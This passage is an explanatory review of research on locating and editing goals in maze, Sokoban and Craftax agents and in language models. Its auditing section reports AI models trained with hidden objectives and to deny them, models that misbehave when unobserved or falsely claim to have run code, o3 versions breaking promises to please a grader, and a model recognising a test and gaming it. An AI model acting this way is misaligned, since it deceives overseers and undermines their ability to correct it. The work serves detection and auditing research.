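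The team agreed. One of the researchers added that retargeting the search inside an artificial general intelligence did not seem very practical, and that the main interest of the work was in how training forms motivations. This was a considerable concession, since others had taken the maze result as encouragement for retargeting.

An experiment could separate the two interpretations, but this network is poorly suited to it because it only learned to seek cheese. Suppose a maze contained a piece of cheese and a key, and the agent had learned to fetch either. An edit to a belief has to specify a place, so the experimenter would have to change the edit whenever the key moved. The same edit to the goal would send the agent to the key in every maze, wherever the key was. The +5.5 edit is clearly the first kind. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a follow-up on an agent with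 several targets, comes closer to the second, because adding the same amount at every position in a channel redirected the agent.

A second test would use an agent that also has to report where the cheese is. If an edit sent the agent somewhere new and the agent reported the cheese there, the edit would have changed a belief, but if the agent still reported the cheese's true location, the edit would have changed what it was pursuing. Adams and Dickinson's rats passed a similar test when they stopped pressing a lever for food they had come to dislike, although what they knew about the lever had not changed.

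The difference matters a great deal for the claim about explicit goals, though hardly at all for someone who only wants the mouse to walk to a certain square. If the objection is right, Mini and colleagues edited part of the changing state x and not a separate goal g, and the preference for cheese is somewhere in the later layers, possibly spread across several components. Because the network only ever sought one kind of object, it needed to keep track of where that object was but not which kind to seek. The researchers found they could overwrite the stored location.

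### Many carriers

Mini and colleagues describe the network's goals as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". The goals are only weakly retargetable, largely because they are redundant and distributed. If someone changes one channel, ten others still mark the real cheese's location, as do any undiscovered parts of the network that carry the same information. This is why small changes to eleven channels worked better than a large change to one. Flint's tree presents a more severe form of this difficulty, because every cell has its own copy of the instructions for leaf shape.

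Even so, the edits took little effort to find. A few people looked through 128 channels by eye and tried out some numbers, and anyone can now aim the mouse at a different square by choosing a different position in the grid. But the edits can't improve on the skills the network already has. The mouse learned to search for cheese near the top right, and it follows a false target best when the target is on the way there.

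Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 of these networks, each with the cheese in a block of a different size. Turner found that subtracting a cheese vector worked on every network that ever detoured to reach the cheese, though less cleanly on some. Each network needed its own vector. The same method of subtracting one set of activations from another soon became a common way to steer language models.

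Adding the top-right vector draws the mouse more strongly to the top-right corner, but the vector alters the whole layer. Neither Mini and colleagues nor the July follow-up identified channels that represent the corner as a destination. The follow-up found only channels late in the network that push the mouse up or to the right, whether or not there is cheese in that direction.

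## Goals encoded in shared channels and in plans

A master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, a follow-up to the maze study, found that an agent that collects keys uses the same channels for every target, rather than a separate channel for each. The level of activation in those channels indicates which target is current.

### One set of channels for four targets

The agent plays Heist, a maze game from the same collection as the cheese maze. A gem lies behind up to three locks, and each lock opens only with the key of its own colour. In the hardest mazes, the agent must always take the blue key, then the green, then the red. The network has five convolutional layers, a third as many as the cheese network. It trained for about 800 million steps on an endless supply of new mazes and mastered the game.

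To see how the network distinguishes its targets, the researcher put one object in a T-shaped maze and had the agent walk toward it. The researcher recorded the network's activations for four versions of each picture from the walk, with a blue key, a green key, a red key or a gem in the same spot. The same channels were active in all four versions. As the agent walked, a channel's average activation rose and fell in almost the same pattern for every object, but at a different level. The patterns for different objects had an average correlation of 0.931 in the last convolutional layer and 0.956 in an earlier one.

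Goals can share channels and still be explicit, since the walker's register also uses the same cell for every possible goal. But the register holds only the goal, whereas these channels also carry information about the layout of the maze.

If the level of activation marks the target, then raising or lowering it should change the target. The researcher tested this in a cross-shaped maze without locks. Each arm contained one of the four objects, and their positions varied between trials. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time. The researcher then added the same constant to every activation in a layer. In the last convolutional layer, adding 4.8 sent the agent to the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time, the highest rate for red in that layer. With the most extreme constants, the agent more often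 failed to collect anything, but it could still find its way around.

Other layers gave different results. In an early layer, adding only 0.3 sent the agent to the red key 75% of the time. The gem was the hardest target to select. Adding the best constant in the first layer sent the agent to the gem 50% of the time, compared with 3% in the last convolutional layer.

Selecting the red key therefore takes a negative constant in one layer and a positive one in another, and the researcher could not easily predict which value would work. An editor has to try a range of constants, but this takes much less work than retraining, and steering vectors like those that worked on the cheese network were far less effective here.

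The constant can't encode a location, because the objects changed places between trials, so it is more like an edit to a goal than the false cheese was. But it could still work by giving the agent a false belief about its progress. The average activation of some channels jumps whenever the agent collects something. In one channel, it rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 at the end. The researcher suggests that adding a constant makes the start of the game resemble a later stage, when the green key is next. If so, the agent may still have its usual goal of taking the keys in order, but the network wrongly registers the blue key as already collected. This doesn't explain why subtracting a constant leads the agent to the red key, and the researcher could only guess at some kind of wraparound.

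The low averages come from patches of strongly negative activations in the parts of the maze where the agent still has something to do. When the agent takes a key, the activations around the key's location rise to nearly zero. The researcher used this for a second kind of edit, setting the activations in three of the four arms to zero. The agent could still walk anywhere, but in every trial it went to the remaining arm. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect. The agent avoided the zeroed arms regardless of which objects were in them, so the edit selects a place, and an editor who wants to send the agent to the green key has to know where the key is.

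The zeroing experiment is the better evidence of how the network normally works, because zero is within the usual range of activations. The constants push a whole layer outside that range, and the researcher warns that they may work through a different mechanism from the one that normally selects the target.

Probes could read the current target from the network with up to 99.3% accuracy. They failed in the first layer, succeeded in the middle of the network and became less accurate toward the end, where the direction of the next move was easier to read. This suggests that the network first identifies its target and then computes how to reach it. However, the keys that remain in the maze determine which key is the next target, so a probe could score well just by detecting which keys are missing.

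The network might still have a separate feature for each target, all overlapping in the same channels. The researcher looked for such features with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The autoencoders' features behaved much like the original channels. Strengthening a single feature at one spot could draw the agent there and away from various objects, depending on the strength. Most of the strengths that worked were well above normal, so this is weaker evidence than the zeroing experiment.

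All these results come from one game and one small network, and most come from a single checkpoint, a copy of the network saved during training. The negative patches also appeared in other checkpoints, but the roles of individual channels varied between them, so an editor might have to find new constants for each checkpoint. Within these limits, the thesis shows that a person can redirect an agent whose goal has no channel of its own, though the edits only selected among four objects the agent had already learned to collect.

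### Reading a plan square by square

A system's state can also contain a plan, which is easy to mistake for a goal. The clearest examples come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player must push every box on a walled board onto a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a trained agent that plays on an 8 by 8 board with four boxes. Its designers gave it no search procedure and no model of how moves change the board. The agent has three layers, each with 32 channels of 8 by 8 numbers, and it updates them three times before every move. Unlike the maze network, it carries these numbers over from one move to the next, so it can build a plan gradually.

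Earlier evidence of planning came from behaviour. Agents of this type solve more puzzles if an experimenter makes them wait before their first move. *Pacing Outside the Box* reports that one such agent often paces before starting a puzzle, probably to gain time for computation.

Bush and colleagues looked for the plan itself by training probes to answer two questions about each square. One was the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the other was the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. A probe received only the 32 activations at the square's own position, g. For each answer k, it had a list of 32 weights, w_k, and calculated

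score(k) = w_k · g

The probe's prediction was the answer with the highest score. These probes did far better than probes given the board itself as input, which suggests that the agent had already computed the predictions.

The answers for all 64 squares form a map of arrows, most of which join up into routes from boxes to target squares. The routes grow over several updates, forward from the boxes and backward from the target squares, often several at once. In one puzzle, the first route took a box through a corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box. Over the next few updates, the arrows changed to a longer route that worked. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the arrows shifted to a way around it. The agent formed routes even when the researchers had removed it from the board.

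### Writing a different plan

The probes' weights can also be used as steering vectors. To make the state at a square represent answer k, Bush and colleagues added the weights for that answer to the activations:

new g = g + α w_k

where α sets the strength and was 1 in the main experiments. The probe's score for k then rises by α(w_k · w_k), which is always positive because it is a sum of squares.

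The researchers designed two types of puzzle, each offering a short route and a long one. In the first type, the routes led the agent to the boxes. In the second, they were routes for pushing one box to a target square. The agent normally chose the short route. The researchers added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the beginning of the long one. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they also tried random vectors of about the same size. The table gives the success rates for 200 puzzles of each type.

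| Layer edited | Agent's path | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, although their results varied widely between sets. A disturbance on the short route is sometimes enough to divert the agent. But the trained vectors did much better, and the probes showed that the agent's plan had changed along with its behaviour.

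The edits had little effect if α was too low and disrupted the agent if α was too high. Leaving out the "never" vectors made the edits less successful, especially for the agent's own path. The researchers also had to keep editing during the game, adding the "never" vectors at every step and the direction vector until the agent had entered the long path or started pushing the box.

In another experiment, the edits made the agent play better. The researchers designed 200 puzzles with a box next to a target square at the entrance to a corridor. Pushing the box straight onto the target blocks the corridor and makes the puzzle unsolvable, because another box at the far end also needs moving. Without extra time to think, the agent made this mistake in all 200 puzzles. When the researchers wrote into its state that it would step into the corridor, or that it would push the first box out of the way,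 it solved puzzles it would otherwise have failed. The results depended on the layer. In the second layer, editing the agent's path was highly successful, but editing the box's route worked no better than random vectors.

### How the agent builds its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the plan can be read even without probes. They inspected all 96 channels of a similar Sokoban network and identified 59 "path channels" that hold parts of the plan. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for instance, a high number at a square means that a box there will go right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover later moves. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the later push stays in a long-term channel until the first is complete.

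To test these labels, the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step. The share of puzzles the network solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 path channels chosen at random.

The network's parameters contain the procedure that builds the plan in its state. Some parameters start short segments of route beside boxes and target squares. Others, the plan extension kernels, lengthen a segment by copying its activation to the next square. They extend a route more strongly in a straight line than around a corner, so the network tends to turn only when it can't go straight. If a route hits a wall, a negative number appears there and spreads back along the route, erasing it until another branch can take over. When two routes for a box compete, the stronger one suppresses the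 other. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main components in four more networks they trained separately.

They also measured how reliably they could change the agent's next move by editing different groups of channels.

| What they edited | Next move changed as intended |
|---|---|
| Channels for box movements | 86.3% |
| Channels for agent movements | 53.2% |
| Channels for the next move at the agent's square | 98.9% |
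| Channels that spread the next move across the board | 99.7% |
| Activations, using a probe for box movements | 82.5% |
| Activations, using a probe for agent movements | 20.7% |

The researchers attribute the low score for the agent-movement channels to moves in which the agent was pushing a box, when those channels have no effect. The channels closest to the output have the highest scores. Editing them makes the agent take a particular step, but this shows little about its plan and nothing about its goal.

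One experiment separated the agent's usual preference for short routes from the way it plans. A box could reach its target square by a route of 7 squares or one of 13. The researchers wrote both routes into the starting state, leaving out the last two squares of each. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When they left out three squares of the long route and two of the short one, it chose the short one.

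The path channels don't store a route's length or a preference for shorter routes. The network normally picks a short route because connecting the box to the target square takes fewer updates. The training reward included a penalty of 0.1 for each move, and the network learned to account for it through the speed at which plans grow. This preference is diffuse, in the sense used for goals. The researchers could make the agent take a long route in a particular puzzle, but they had no number they could change to make it prefer long routes in general.

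They could, however, edit the network's ability to plan. On boards much larger than those used in training, routes faded before they were complete. Multiplying the parameters that update and maintain the state by 1.2 let routes grow further, and the network solved a puzzle on a 40-by-40 board that it had previously failed. Multiplying them by 1.4 could leave its plans stuck in loops.

### Editing a plan and editing a goal

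The interventions by Bush and colleagues and by Taufeeque and colleagues made the agent take a longer path, avoid a mistake or make a different move. They didn't change its goal, and a puzzle still counted as solved when the boxes were on the target squares.

Putting an obstacle in the agent's way would be a good test of whether an edit changed its plan or its goal. Suppose an edit makes the agent push a box by the long route, and a wall then appears across that route. If the edit changed only the plan, the agent should look for another way to the same target square. If the edit gave it a new goal, such as lining the boxes up along the left wall, it should look for another way to do that. An edit to the plan also has to specify a route for each puzzle, while an agent with a new goal would find the routes itself.

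Taufeeque and colleagues found eight channels that mostly mark the target squares. Suppose someone edited these channels to replace a real target square with a false one, and the agent then pushed a box to the false square. Like the mouse that walked to false cheese, the agent would probably just be wrong about where the target squares are, and would not have a new goal. The edit might also fail to redirect the agent, because other parts of the network start routes directly from the target squares in the picture.

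The network's plan is explicit and easy to overwrite, but its goal is probably spread across several groups of parameters. Separate groups start routes at boxes and target squares, extend them toward each other, and stop them when they meet. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path channels to an internal measure of how good each move is, and hope that identifying a model's goal directly will help people correct goals that training got wrong. But the values in these channels measure how good moves are for reaching a fixed goal, so giving the network a different goal would require changing how it computes them.

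This is a mixed result for the hope of redirecting a whole search. The Sokoban agents are good evidence that training can produce a search without anyone designing it, but this search is specialised, and Wentworth's proposal requires a general one. Bush and colleagues think the agent learned a method particularly suited to Sokoban, where boxes and target squares provide obvious places to start. This is closer to what Shah expected, a planner closely tuned to its training task. As *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* notes, retargeting isn't feasible in this environment, presumably because every puzzle has the same goal.

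That study therefore looked for goals in Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which an agent earns rewards for many achievements. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters. The researcher trained probes to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that received only the agent's observations, since the situation often made the best next step obvious. Using the probes' weights as steering vectors did not make the agent pursue other goals.

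Changing the parameters worked better. The researcher further trained copies of the agent, each with a reward for a single task such as killing cows, making torches or placing stone on water, and then transplanted only the parameters that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million parameters was enough for the original agent to match the fully retrained copy on the new task. Transplanting the changes for two tasks at once usually made the agent pursue both.

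These transplants are small, but finding each one requires retraining, as did finding the saved difference that sends the table walker to one particular square. The researcher thinks the transplants probably strengthen reflexes the agent already had, such as heading for nearby coal, rather than redirect any long-term planning. It is also unclear how to use the method for a goal unlike those in the agent's training. The researcher suggests that this might matter less for agents built on language models, which may have learned from text about almost any goal someone would want to give them.

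## Reading and changing goals in language models

A user can give a language model a new goal by typing a sentence, but other things may also direct the model. Its goal may be in the prompt, as text that anyone with access can rewrite. It may be in the activations the model computes while it works on a task. Or it may be a disposition, such as a tendency to flatter users, that training has fixed in the parameters and that appears across many prompts.

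### A goal in the prompt

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, mazes drawn in text, with A marking the agent's position, G the goal and # the walls. They told the model to reach G in as few steps as possible, and it chose one move at a time. Its moves were optimal 97% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 79% of the time on 15-by-15 grids.

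A person can retarget this agent just by typing the G somewhere else. The researchers swapped the positions of A and G in 300 grids and found no significant change in the agent's accuracy or success rate. The prompt therefore works much like the walker's goal register, in that anyone can read the goal and replace it.

But the prompt did not fully determine what the agent pursued. In some grids, the agent needed a key to get through a locked door, and it always fetched the key. The researchers then removed the door, making the key useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. In another grid, two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The agent collected that key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. If so, rewriting the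 goal in the prompt would not remove that association.

### What probes found during the task

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-OSS-20B reads the whole prompt, writes its reasoning, and then gives its move. Arghal and colleagues recorded its activations at three formatting tokens just before the reasoning and three just after.

They trained a probe to predict, from these activations and a square's coordinates, whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units classified about 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% on 11-by-11 grids. A linear probe, which can only weight and add the activations, classified 39.1% correctly on the same grids. The better probe identified the goal square 83 to 99% of the time, but it also labelled several nearby squares as the goal. When the researchers took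 only its best guess, it was on average less than two squares from the true position, even on the largest grids.

After the model had reasoned, the map became harder to read. Overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, and the probe found the goal less often. But another probe, which predicted the agent's next ten moves together, became more accurate on the very next move, rising from 41.5% before the reasoning to 66.5% after it (chance is 25%). For five or more moves, the activations from before the reasoning were more informative. The probe got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% by chance.

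The researchers think reasoning shifts what the model's activations represent from the layout of the maze toward the immediate choice. It may also matter that the model has by then written part of its plan as text. It can attend to that text, so the activations at the last few tokens don't need to contain the whole route.

The decoded maps explain some of the agent's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. In those cases, the agent may have been pursuing the goal sensibly with an imprecise idea of where things were. However, the agent's moves matched the best route on the real grid about 87% of the time, compared with about 82.5% for the best route on the decoded map, so the probes evidently missed some information that the model used.

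To test whether the model uses the information the probes read, the researchers made pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of either the agent or the goal, so that the two grids called for different moves. They then copied activations from one run into the other. Copying all the layers together always changed the move, but copying a single layer never did in 456 attempts, although they tried only three layers individually.

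The second result does little to locate the goal inside the model. Replacing every layer's activations for the text of the grid has the same effect on the rest of the computation as typing a different grid, and replacing them at the token just before the answer largely copies a decision that has already been computed. The study shows that an observer can roughly read the goal's position from the model's activations, but it doesn't identify a part that holds the goal, and the only practical way it offers to change the destination is to change the prompt. Like the edits to the maze-solving mouse, it concerns the model's belief about where the goal is, not whatever makes the model try to get there.

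### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a more easily edited target in the way Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". The researchers translated the model's activations into a large set of features, many of which stand for recognisable concepts. Although the model produces one token at a time, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line.

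When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They then inserted features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. In 70% of cases, the model ended the line with the inserted word. For instance, after a first line that ended in "gentle light", the model normally finished with "the peaceful night", but with "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

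The model composed a line that made sense of the new ending, rather than just putting the new word at the end of the old sentence, so it could still write toward a chosen word after the edit. This is retargeting on a very small scale. The edit was also precise, since in the carrot poem the insertion worked only at the line break.

However, "green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so changing the word the model planned to end the line with made it fail to write the rhyming couplet the prompt asked for. In the route planner example, this is like changing Sacramento to Fresno while the request to reach Seattle stays the same. The researchers also found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their method may have missed some plans.

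Other models differ in how much they depend on such a plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested more than ten model sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three families, probes could detect information about the coming rhyme at the line break, and more clearly in larger models. But when the researchers copied activations between runs, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. In the others, the information was present but didn't seem to affect the rhyme.

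*What's the Plan?* reports that steering can nevertheless change the rhyme in many models. The two results are compatible because a large enough change to the activations can alter the output at a place where the model's own plan normally has little influence.

### Auditing models for hidden objectives

Unlike a goal written in the prompt, a disposition fixed by training may be unknown even to the developer. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could uncover such a disposition. They trained a language model to do whatever it believed would be rated highly by reward models, which are networks that score another model's answers during training. Four teams then examined the model without knowing its objective, and three identified it.

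Results from a single model are weak evidence of which methods of investigation work in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, including Marks, therefore built 56 models to test such methods on (*AuditBench*, 2026). Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a particular country. They combined two ways of instilling each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess to it. Many of these behaviours are closer to habits than to goals, but an auditor faces a similar problem with both.

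The auditor was an AI agent that questioned the suspect model and then submitted ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with conversation alone and 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used another AI model to write many different texts for the suspect model to continue outside the usual chat format.

Tools that read or altered activations did worse than this. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker of the two kinds of training against confession. They made hardly any difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Adding a steering vector for honesty reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%. The tools did poorly partly because the agent often failed to use them well. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it called some tools too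 rarely, confused relevant evidence with noise, or couldn't turn the evidence into a hypothesis.

Auditors can also report objectives that a model doesn't have. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes an auditor that read answers from an ordinary Llama model with no planted behaviour. When the prompt forbade the model to deny having a goal, the auditor correctly concluded in only 8% of cases that nothing was hidden. It typically reported a goal of maximising user engagement, which the model had made up. With two other prompts, the auditor was right about half the time. A high detection rate therefore means little unless the same auditor also clears models that have no hidden objective.

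Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test for a suspected behaviour by giving the model a small amount of further training on blatant examples of it. They let only a fraction of the trainable parameters change, usually 3 to 25%. A model that already has the behaviour in some situations should learn to show it everywhere more easily than a model without it.

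The researchers first tried this on five models that misbehaved only when the prompt suggested that nobody would review their answers. Each was paired with a model that lacked the hidden behaviour. Ten kinds of prompting attack did not distinguish the models in each pair, but the limited training did. The researchers also tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training only 5% of a low-rank adapter brought out this behaviour at 64% of the level reached by training the whole adapter. Two behaviours that nobody had found in the model, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, did not appear.

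An auditor can use this method to detect a disposition without locating anything that carries it, but has to guess the behaviour first and write examples of it. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

### When the goal is whatever the grader wants

The objective that Marks and colleagues planted did not specify any particular behaviour, so what the model did depended on what it believed about reward models. Ordinary training could produce a similar goal by accident, because reinforcement learning often rewards models based on scores from an automated grader. As with other misgeneralized goals, behaviour alone may not distinguish a model with such a goal from one that tries to do what its developers intended.

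*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated these possibilities by changing what models believed. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on about 9,200 invented documents, including articles, memos and textbooks. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate.

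The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. They measured the influence of the grader by the difference between the two copies:

gap = rate of broken promises when the grader rewards completion − rate when the grader rewards honesty

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one capability-focused training run with no safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time under one belief and 24% under the other, a gap of 16 points. For the late version, the rates were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 points.

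In 14 other coding tests, the documents were about style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The later versions again tended to side more with the grader against users or leadership. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership, the results changed much less during training, so the later versions had probably not just become more responsive to any document. The researchers also checked the method on three models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified the party each model was trained to please.

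To see what happens in such a model, suppose the walker's register contains an instruction to go to whichever square is written on a noticeboard, instead of a square's number. While the board shows 3, the walker goes to square 3 and returns there after every push. If someone writes 8 on the board, the walker goes to square 8, although nobody has touched the register. The walker still has the same goal, but the goal's content has changed because the walker's information has changed, so an observer might conclude that the goal is new.

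A model that wants whatever the grader wants will keep its promises as long as it believes the grader rewards honesty. Overwriting its aim of being honest would be like replacing a subgoal, since the model could work out again what the grader rewards. A lasting change would require replacing the part of its goal that refers to the grader.

Retraining can fail for the same reason. If developers penalise a model for breaking promises, it may learn to value keeping them, or it may learn only that this grader punishes broken promises. Højmark and colleagues point out that in the second case, training would affect behaviour in a narrower range of situations.

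They used fine-tuning to instil the new beliefs, so their own edit does not count as retargeting without retraining. They could have stated the grader's preferences in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise such a statement as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 did so and chose the code that users preferred, apparently to pass the test. Fine-tuning also had side effects. In the early version of o3, both sets of documents made broken promises less common, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to honesty.

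There is some evidence that a model's representation of its grader can be edited. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which steering against that representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training.

### Finding a fact and editing it

In much of this work, researchers assume that if they know where a network stores something, they also know where to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on facts, which are easier to check than goals. They used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it reproduced correctly.

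Researchers used causal tracing to locate facts in a language model. In one example, the model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researchers then add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. They leave the noise at the input and restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers. If the probability recovers, those layers carry information about the fact.

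ROME changes a fact by altering the parameters in one chosen layer so that the model gives a false answer, such as a different city. It generally did not work better in layers where tracing had a larger effect, so tracing does not seem to show where to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 in layer 6, which ROME uses by default, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

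These percentages partly reflect how well ROME works. In every layer the researchers tested except the last, it achieved more than 96% of the greatest possible change, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to predict. But they found the same lack of connection with other editing methods, models and measures of success. They also designed four variants of the editing task, in case overwriting a fact was too different from tracing it. Tracing helped to predict success in only one, which closely copied the tracing procedure, and even there, always editing an early or middle layer would have worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

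A possible explanation is that a fact passes through many layers on its way to the output, so an editor can override it at many of them without removing the original. An editor therefore didn't need to know where a fact was stored to change what the model said. In the later work on goals, probes of the maze-walking language model detected the goal's position in layers where copying activations had no effect on the next move.

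### How reliably steering vectors work

The most common way to edit a language model's activations is to add a steering vector. Researchers make it much as Mini and colleagues made the cheese vector, but they average the difference in activations over many pairs of texts, where one text in each pair shows a behaviour and the other doesn't. Steering takes less compute than fine-tuning and is easy to adjust, but a simpler alternative is to ask the model to behave differently.

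*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two small Gemma models from Google. Most methods had to make the model express each of 500 concepts in its answers to ordinary requests. Another AI model scored every answer from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, staying relevant to the request and being fluent. The table gives average changes from the unmodified model for the smaller Gemma on English requests.

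| Method | What it changes | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | Text | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Low-rank adapter | Parameters | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Full fine-tuning | Parameters | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| A-PSR, a trained method that steers every layer | Activations | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Simple average difference | Activations | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

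The figures for full fine-tuning come from only 13 concepts and the rest from 50, so small differences between full fine-tuning and the other methods mean little. The simple vector, which is closest to the one used on the mouse, had about a third of the effect of a prompt and did more damage. The best trained method had a stronger effect than the prompt but also made answers less relevant. When Yang and colleagues combined eleven kinds of side effect, including losses in mathematics, knowledge and safety, they found that in both models no method of steering activations beat prompting without causing more harm overall.

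The comparison favours prompts in one respect, because a model has no reason to resist a request to mention a concept. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested behaviours closer to goals, including resistance to being shut down, willingness to accept correction and preference for immediate reward. Raj steered seven behaviours in both directions in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, giving 56 combinations.

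For each combination, Raj chose the strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering scores on three general tests by more than a set limit, then checked the result on new questions. With a limit of 1 percentage point, 32 of the 56 combinations had no useful strength, and only 9 of the other 24 passed the check. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 passed, and with 5 points, 43 of 56. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect on the behaviour, so the direction of the successful vectors mattered. The average gain was modest, about 12 percentage points in the probability of the intended answer.

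The limits also protected only the abilities Raj had chosen to measure. At the settings chosen for the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10.2 points. That test used only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. Steering can also reduce larger models' performance. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that on Llama-3.3-70B, the best method stayed within about 3 points of the original score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while another lost 16 points when it steered toward honesty.

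Most of Raj's measurements came from questions with two possible answers, and the effects did not always carry over to free writing. Steering toward sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) raised its average score from 2.29 to 2.77 on a scale of 0 to 4, and steering against it lowered the score to 1.35. Steering against refusal reduced it, but steering toward refusal did not increase it. Steering in either direction slightly increased hallucination, the invention of false information.

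An average can also hide failures on individual prompts. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the vectors for the six least steerable behaviours moved about half the answers in the wrong direction. Side effects on other behaviours are also common. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), which covers 67 behaviours in three models, found cases where steering toward one behaviour strengthened a second, but steering toward the second weakened the first. It also found that an editor can often predict side effects before steering, including whether a behaviour will become stronger or weaker.
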